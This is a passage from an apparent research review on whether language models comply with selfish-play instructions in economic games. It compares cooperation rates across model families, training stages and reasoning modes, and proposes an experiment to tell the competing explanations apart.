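| Change from the default when told to be selfish | 0.50 | 0.05 | A responds more |
| Selfish compliance share | 0.71 | 0.20 | A follows the selfish instruction better |
| Cooperative compliance share | 0.50 | 0.80 | B follows the cooperative instruction better |
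| Cooperative share minus selfish share | −0.21 | 0.60 | The asymmetry runs in opposite directions |

The instruction changed A's play ten times as much as B's, so the difference between the models matters to someone who wants to know whether the instruction works, though someone who just wants a selfish bargainer can treat them as equal. B's selfish share is also much less certain. If each rate came from 200 independent decisions, the standard error would be about 0.15 for B's share and 0.04 for A's, so B might not have responded at all.

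Even the shares can mislead. Suppose both models misread the game in a way that produces cooperation in 20% of rounds, whatever the prompt asks for. Both then obeyed perfectly, because they removed all the cooperation that an instruction could remove. Comparing families therefore requires explaining the remaining cooperation as well as measuring each model's default cooperation rate.

The collective-risk game of Huynh and colleagues allows a real comparison between model families. With no risk of loss, adding a selfish objective to the neutral wording produced compliance shares of 0.98 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.93 for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 0.73 for Qwen3-235B and 0.08 for Grok 4.20. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed least under the selfish objective, but it had also contributed almost nothing under the neutral wording alone. Its compliance share of 0.5 is almost no evidence about obedience because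 it rests on a difference of 0.2 units.

### How much defaults differ

Felipe Affonso's *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* is the widest survey of default behaviour, covering 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The prompts gave the rules, the history and the number of rounds, but did not assign the models a disposition. Affonso labelled the actions with neutral letters and randomised both the letters and their order.

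Average cooperation across ten of the games ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Among OpenAI's small models, it fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 38.5% for GPT-4.1 Mini and 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini. Among Google's Flash models, it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 to 28.5% for 2.5 and 56.8% for 3. Neither trend holds across all of each company's models, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro only 35.7%. The three largest developers in the survey have all since released newer models, so these figures do not show how their current products behave.

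Affonso calls the developer the strongest predictor of cooperation. However, a calculation from the published rates shows that differences between developers account for only about 40% of the variation among the 25 models, and differences between models from the same developer account for the other 60%. Knowing a model's family is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the default cooperation rate of the exact model under test.

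The survey's models are also hard to rank directly because they faced different opponents. Sixteen mostly smaller models played each other, themselves and scripted opponents, while nine frontier models played only scripted opponents. The frontier models' opponents were often more cooperative, which affects the comparison because most models cooperate more when their opponents do. As a rough correction, the last column below uses the published cooperation rates after each kind of opponent move to estimate how often each model would cooperate after round one if its opponent cooperated half the time. All figures are percentages.

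| Model | Published default | Opponent had just cooperated | Cooperation after cooperation | Cooperation after defection | Adjusted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5 | 72 | 92.8 | 4.5 | 49 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.8 | 62 | 83.6 | 0.3 | 42 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 50.3 | 56 | 67.2 | 18.3 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.4 | 66 | 64.8 | 4.8 | 35 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39.8 | 50 | 68.5 | 5.1 | 37 |
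| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.7 | 52 | 62.8 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 8.3 | 27 | 12.5 | 6.1 | 9 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5 | 31 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2 |

The gap between Opus and Haiku shrinks from 32 points to 12, and GPT-5.4 drops below Haiku. The large gap between GPT-5 Nano and the others remains. The correction probably goes too far for the cooperative models, since some of their opponents cooperated only because the models had done so first.

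In two of the four prisoner's dilemmas, a lower cooperation rate need not mean a worse result for the pair. In one, T is 7, R is 3 and S is 0, so two players who take turns exploiting each other average 3.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. In the other, T is 6 and the two patterns tie.

Last-round cooperation varied just as widely, from about 57% for Opus 4.6 to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. Even Anthropic's models ended games differently. Opus cooperated no less in the tenth round than in the ninth, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's cooperation rate fell from 60.9% to 32.2%. Opus rarely cooperated after an opponent's defection at any stage, which suggests that most of its last-round cooperation was with opponents who had just cooperated.

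These results all show default behavior, without an instruction to play selfishly. Affonso had registered tests with personality prompts but did not run them at scale. Opus might defect in every round when told to be selfish. Its high default cooperation would then show only that it had no reason to defect without that instruction. GPT-5 Nano already defects by default, so it would look perfectly selfish even if it ignored the instruction.

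### Five explanations of what remains

At least five things could explain why a model still cooperates when told to play selfishly. These explanations predict different behaviour in the situations where selfish play is easiest to define.

| Explanation | Against an unconditional cooperator | In a known last round | Base model compared with its tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training left a prosocial disposition | Keeps cooperating, even when it knows the opponent's rule | Cooperates | The tuned version cooperates more |
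| Cooperation is sensible reciprocity | May cooperate at first, then exploits the opponent | Defects | No fixed difference in rates, but the tuned version may time its defections better |
| The model misunderstands the game | Cooperates about as often as with other opponents | Does not change its play | Cooperation can rise or fall as the tuned version corrects the error |
| The model imitates human play | Mostly cooperates, with some exploitation | Cooperates in perhaps 10 to 20% of games | The base model shows the pattern at least as strongly |
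| The model refuses to act selfishly | Objects or gives no valid move | Does the same | Only the tuned version refuses |

A base model has had no instruction or preference training, so if that training creates a concern for others, the concern should be missing or weaker in the base model. If the cooperation instead comes from imitating people, it should be at least as strong in the base model, because a base model learns by continuing human writing.

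Reciprocating cooperation is consistent with an instruction to play selfishly when it raises the model's own payoff. Gemini 3.1 Pro's aggressive strategies cooperated the most of any model's and earned the most. But a model can also return cooperation out of habit, without working out what it gains. Such a model would cooperate with an unconditional cooperator and in the last round, just like one with a prosocial disposition. Playing against an unconditional defector can help distinguish the two, because only an unconditionally prosocial model would keep cooperating.

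Misunderstanding covers several errors, including choosing an action by its label and mistaking penalties for rewards, which could explain the reversals in Qwen and Grok. A model that understands the payoffs may still lose count of the rounds and miss its last chance to defect.

A cooperation rate can leave out refusals entirely, so testers need to report them separately and check whether the model also refuses a reworded request that is equally selfish.

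### GPT-4o with a self-interested prompt

Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tested GPT-4o in a one-shot sequential prisoner's dilemma, where one player moves first and the other sees that move before choosing. Most of these explanations make clear predictions for this game. The model stated what it would do as the first player, and as the second player after each possible first move. The team ran 50 sessions with each of six sets of payoffs and compared the answers with those of 112 people in an earlier experiment.

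The second player doesn't have to guess the other player's move and cannot expect a later reward, so a selfish second player always defects. The table gives average cooperation over the six sets of payoffs.

| Player | Moving first | After cooperation | After defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o, default | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4o, self-interested prompt | 0.66 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
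| GPT-4o, fine-tuned for self-interest | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, default | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

The self-interested prompt did not reduce GPT-4o's cooperation with someone who had already cooperated. In one-shot trust games, GPT-4o returned money 95% of the time by default and 97% of the time with this prompt, although doing so could only lower its own payoff. This is some of the clearest evidence that a selfish prompt can fail completely even when defection is certain to earn more.

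The fall from 0.97 to 0.66 when the model moves first is harder to interpret, since a selfish first player might cooperate because it expects the other player to do the same. For one set of payoffs, however, GPT-4o's own average predictions about the other player implied that cooperating would earn about 32 points and defecting about 52. It still cooperated in 52% of sessions, so its choices did not follow from its stated beliefs.

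Lu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's default cooperation is largely insensitive to payoffs. The second player had to give up 45 points to return cooperation in one game and 5 points in another. GPT-4o returned cooperation 90% of the time in the first game and 98% in the second, while people did so 15% and 50% of the time. Raising the value of each point from 50 cents to $5,000 did not change the model's general pattern.

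A very generous player could produce the same result while paying close attention to the payoffs. In the team's model of preferences, β measures how much a player dislikes being ahead, per point of the lead. Leaving out a small additional term for moral reasoning, a second player returns cooperation when

R > T − β(T − S), or β > (T − R) / (T − S)

The threshold ranges from 0.08 to 0.56 across the six games. The team estimated β at 0.61 for GPT-4o and 0.24 for people, so a player with GPT-4o's estimated β would return cooperation in every game they tested. Payoffs of T = 95, R = 20, P = 15 and S = 10 would raise the threshold to 0.88. A generous player with a β of 0.61 would then defect, but a model with a fixed rule of returning cooperation would still cooperate.

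After a defection, GPT-4o cooperated 2% of the time by default but 34% of the time under the selfish prompt. This is a reason to suspect misunderstanding, because a cooperative disposition that partly survived the prompt should have left the rate at or below 2%. With no selfish prompt, replacing the team's version of the instructions with the one written for people raised cooperation after defection from 2% to 95%, and GPT-4o then cooperated about 95% of the time at all three decision points. That could reflect unconditional generosity, but if the cooperative option always came first, as it does in the team's sample training prompt, a habit of choosing the first option could produce the same pattern.

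Replies were also limited to 20 characters, which left no room for written reasoning. By contrast, GPT-4o with a selfish persona never contributed to the public good in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, where the prompt included worked payoff examples and an explicit goal. The two results are easier to explain if GPT-4o needs help working out what selfishness requires than if it has a kindness that selfish prompts cannot override.

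Imitation of human play explains GPT-4o's default behavior poorly, because people returned cooperation only about a third as often as the model did in the same games. The model could still be imitating how people write about cooperation, which may make them seem more cooperative than they are when they play.

### Training a model to be selfish

Lu and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-4o on 400 examples they wrote of the sequential dilemma. Each example had different payoffs, a calculation of the selfish choice and the resulting answer. After this training, GPT-4o never cooperated as the second player.

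A small amount of training therefore reduced the cooperation that remained under the self-interested prompt. The training may have removed a prosocial disposition, but it could equally have corrected a misunderstanding, because the examples taught the model how to compare payoffs as well as which payoffs to prefer. Training one version on the same calculations with a cooperative goal, and then giving it a selfish prompt, would help distinguish these explanations.

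The new behaviour also transferred only partly. The fine-tuned model still returned money in 55% of trust games. It always cooperated when moving first in the dilemma, even when defection was the better choice given its own predictions. Lu and colleagues suggest this happened because cooperation was the best first move in many of the training examples.

### Before and after post-training

*COOPSHIFT* (Liu, Du and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most direct evidence on training. It compares three stages of seven small open model lines, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters: the base model, a version trained on example answers, and a later version trained on preferences or rewards. Copies of each version played one another for 200 rounds in seven games with a total of 84 payoff settings, and the team ran each setting five times.

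The prompts told players that there was a 99% chance of another round and that the goal was to maximise long-run points. This goal is close to a selfish objective, but the prompts did not assign a selfish persona. Every prompt included the goal, so the experiment cannot show what it changed. Cooperation could also serve the goal, since the stated odds implied many more rounds.

When players could see the last 40 rounds, both trained versions cooperated less on average than the base models in each of the six two-action games. In a three-player dilemma about paying to benefit others, base models cooperated about 54% of the time, but this fell to about 14% after training on examples and 10% after the later training stage. Taken at face value, these results are the opposite of what we would expect if training had given the models a prosocial disposition.

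However, the averages combine very different models. This table shows the percentage of decisions in the public goods game that were contributions, averaged over the four payoff levels.

| Model line | Base | Trained on examples | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 | 10 | 7 | 13 |
| SmolLM2 | 100 | 38 | 36 |
| DeepSeekMath | 99 | 36 | 4 |
| InternLM2 | 37 | 39 | 46 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | 16 | 53 | 41 |
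| Llama/Tülu-3 | 98 | 38 | 30 |
| Mistral/Zephyr | 48 | 54 | 89 |

The later version contributed more than the base model in four of the seven model lines. The average fell only because three base models had contributed almost every time, regardless of the payoffs. Those three seem to show a failure to use the payoffs more than strong generosity.

SmolLM2's base model also cooperated in more than 99% of decisions in several other games, but in the traveler's dilemma it almost always made the lowest claims. In that game, two players each claim an amount, the lower claimant gets a bonus, and high claims are the cooperative choice. A model that always chose the first label would behave this way if that label stood for cooperation in the other games and for the lowest claim in this one. An earlier study by an overlapping team used that order in its public goods and traveler's games. If *COOPSHIFT*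 kept it, SmolLM2's apparent change from cooperation to selfishness may simply mean that training removed a tendency to choose the first label.

The trained versions responded more to incentives than the base models. As the return on each contributed unit fell from 0.8 to 0.4, contributions dropped by a fitted 2.9 percentage points in the base models, 9.8 after training on examples and 10.5 at the later training stage. This is consistent with the trained versions understanding the game better, though it does not rule out a change in disposition as well.

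Different training stages also moved cooperation in different directions. The team followed Nemotron-Cascade through seven stages and averaged its cooperation over five games. With 40 rounds visible, cooperation fell from 45.5% to 38.6% when the developer trained the model on human preferences, then rose to 53.1% after the next stage, which rewarded following explicit instructions. Better instruction-following did not lead to more defection here, even though the model was prompted to earn points.

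### Reciprocity without a future

*COOPSHIFT* includes a test that separates sensible reciprocity from the other explanations. The team showed models the same invented histories and asked for one decision. They told models either that the game would end after this round, or that there was a 99% chance of another round and the goal was to maximise long-run points.

In the public goods game, models contributed 73.7% of the time in the final round and 73.2% when the game would probably continue. Contributing in a final round always loses points, so hope of future cooperation cannot explain it. The prompts also stated different goals, which makes the comparison less reliable, but a model that cooperated mainly to encourage future cooperation should still have contributed far less in the final round.

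The models did respond to the other players. In a separate public goods test, showing the record of earlier rounds instead of hiding it lowered final-round contributions by an average of 15.7 points after training on examples and 12.0 points at the later stage. The size of the drop varied widely between model lines. A past defection does not change how much a player loses by contributing in the last round, so this looks like a habit of responding to past behaviour rather than a calculation about the future.

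*The Memory Curse*, an earlier study by an overlapping team (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), found that this habit can also reduce cooperation. Seven models played four dilemmas for up to 500 rounds, with prompts that told them to aim for long-term rewards. In 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, cooperation fell as the models saw more of the history. GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 92.1% of prisoner's dilemma rounds when it could see two earlier rounds, but in 20.6% when it could see 80.

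The team then replaced the visible history with invented cooperative records of the same length, which restored much of the lost cooperation. The content of the history therefore mattered, as reciprocity predicts. In a test of selfish instructions, two models can differ in measured cooperation because of how much history they saw or how an early round went, so a tester should keep both the same.

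### Whether reasoning reduces cooperation

Models that write out long reasoning before they answer might misunderstand less and therefore play more selfishly. Default play in Lu and colleagues' games seems to support this. GPT-4o returned cooperation in 98% of cases, while the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini did so in about 1%. But these models also differ in size and training.

Affonso's survey has more closely matched pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.8% of the time in its standard mode and 39.3% in its thinking mode. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rates were 28.5% and 26.5%. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 cooperated 36.6% of the time, compared with 31.0% for its standard model V3. More reasoning did not consistently make the models in these pairs more selfish.

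*The Memory Curse* found that cooperation over long histories often declined less when models were asked not to write out their reasoning. Reasoning can therefore strengthen retaliation as well as help a model account for the value of future cooperation. Neither result comes from models told to play selfishly, so neither shows whether reasoning helps a model follow that instruction.

None of these four papers compares a base model with its tuned version, or a reasoning model with its standard counterpart, under the same selfish persona, so they don't test whether preference training causes the cooperation that remains under selfish instructions. The results on default behavior weaken that claim, since later training raised cooperation in some model lines and lowered it in others.

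### A test that could separate the explanations

The most informative opponent is an unconditional cooperator whose rule appears in the prompt. A model that knows this rule has no reason to be cautious or to build goodwill. In a ten-round game with the 5-3-1-0 payoffs, a model that still cooperated throughout would earn 30 points instead of the 50 it would earn by always defecting.

The tester would run that game with no disposition, with a selfish instruction, with a cooperative instruction, and with an order to defect in every round, which would control for refusal. The tester would also use comprehension questions and swapped labels to check for misunderstanding.

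Base models are difficult to use as a comparison because they may treat a selfish instruction as text to continue instead of a request. That might explain why a base model kept cooperating, even if it had no unusually strong tendency to cooperate. The version trained on examples is a better baseline because it should already follow requests. If the later version cooperated more than this baseline under the selfish instruction, but still defected when ordered to and interpreted the payoffs correctly, the later training would be the likely cause.

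The seven model lines in *COOPSHIFT* are public. Testing both trained versions of each with four instructions, two label assignments and 30 games per combination would take 3,360 games, or 33,600 rounds. The study's main repeated games totaled about 3.5 million rounds.
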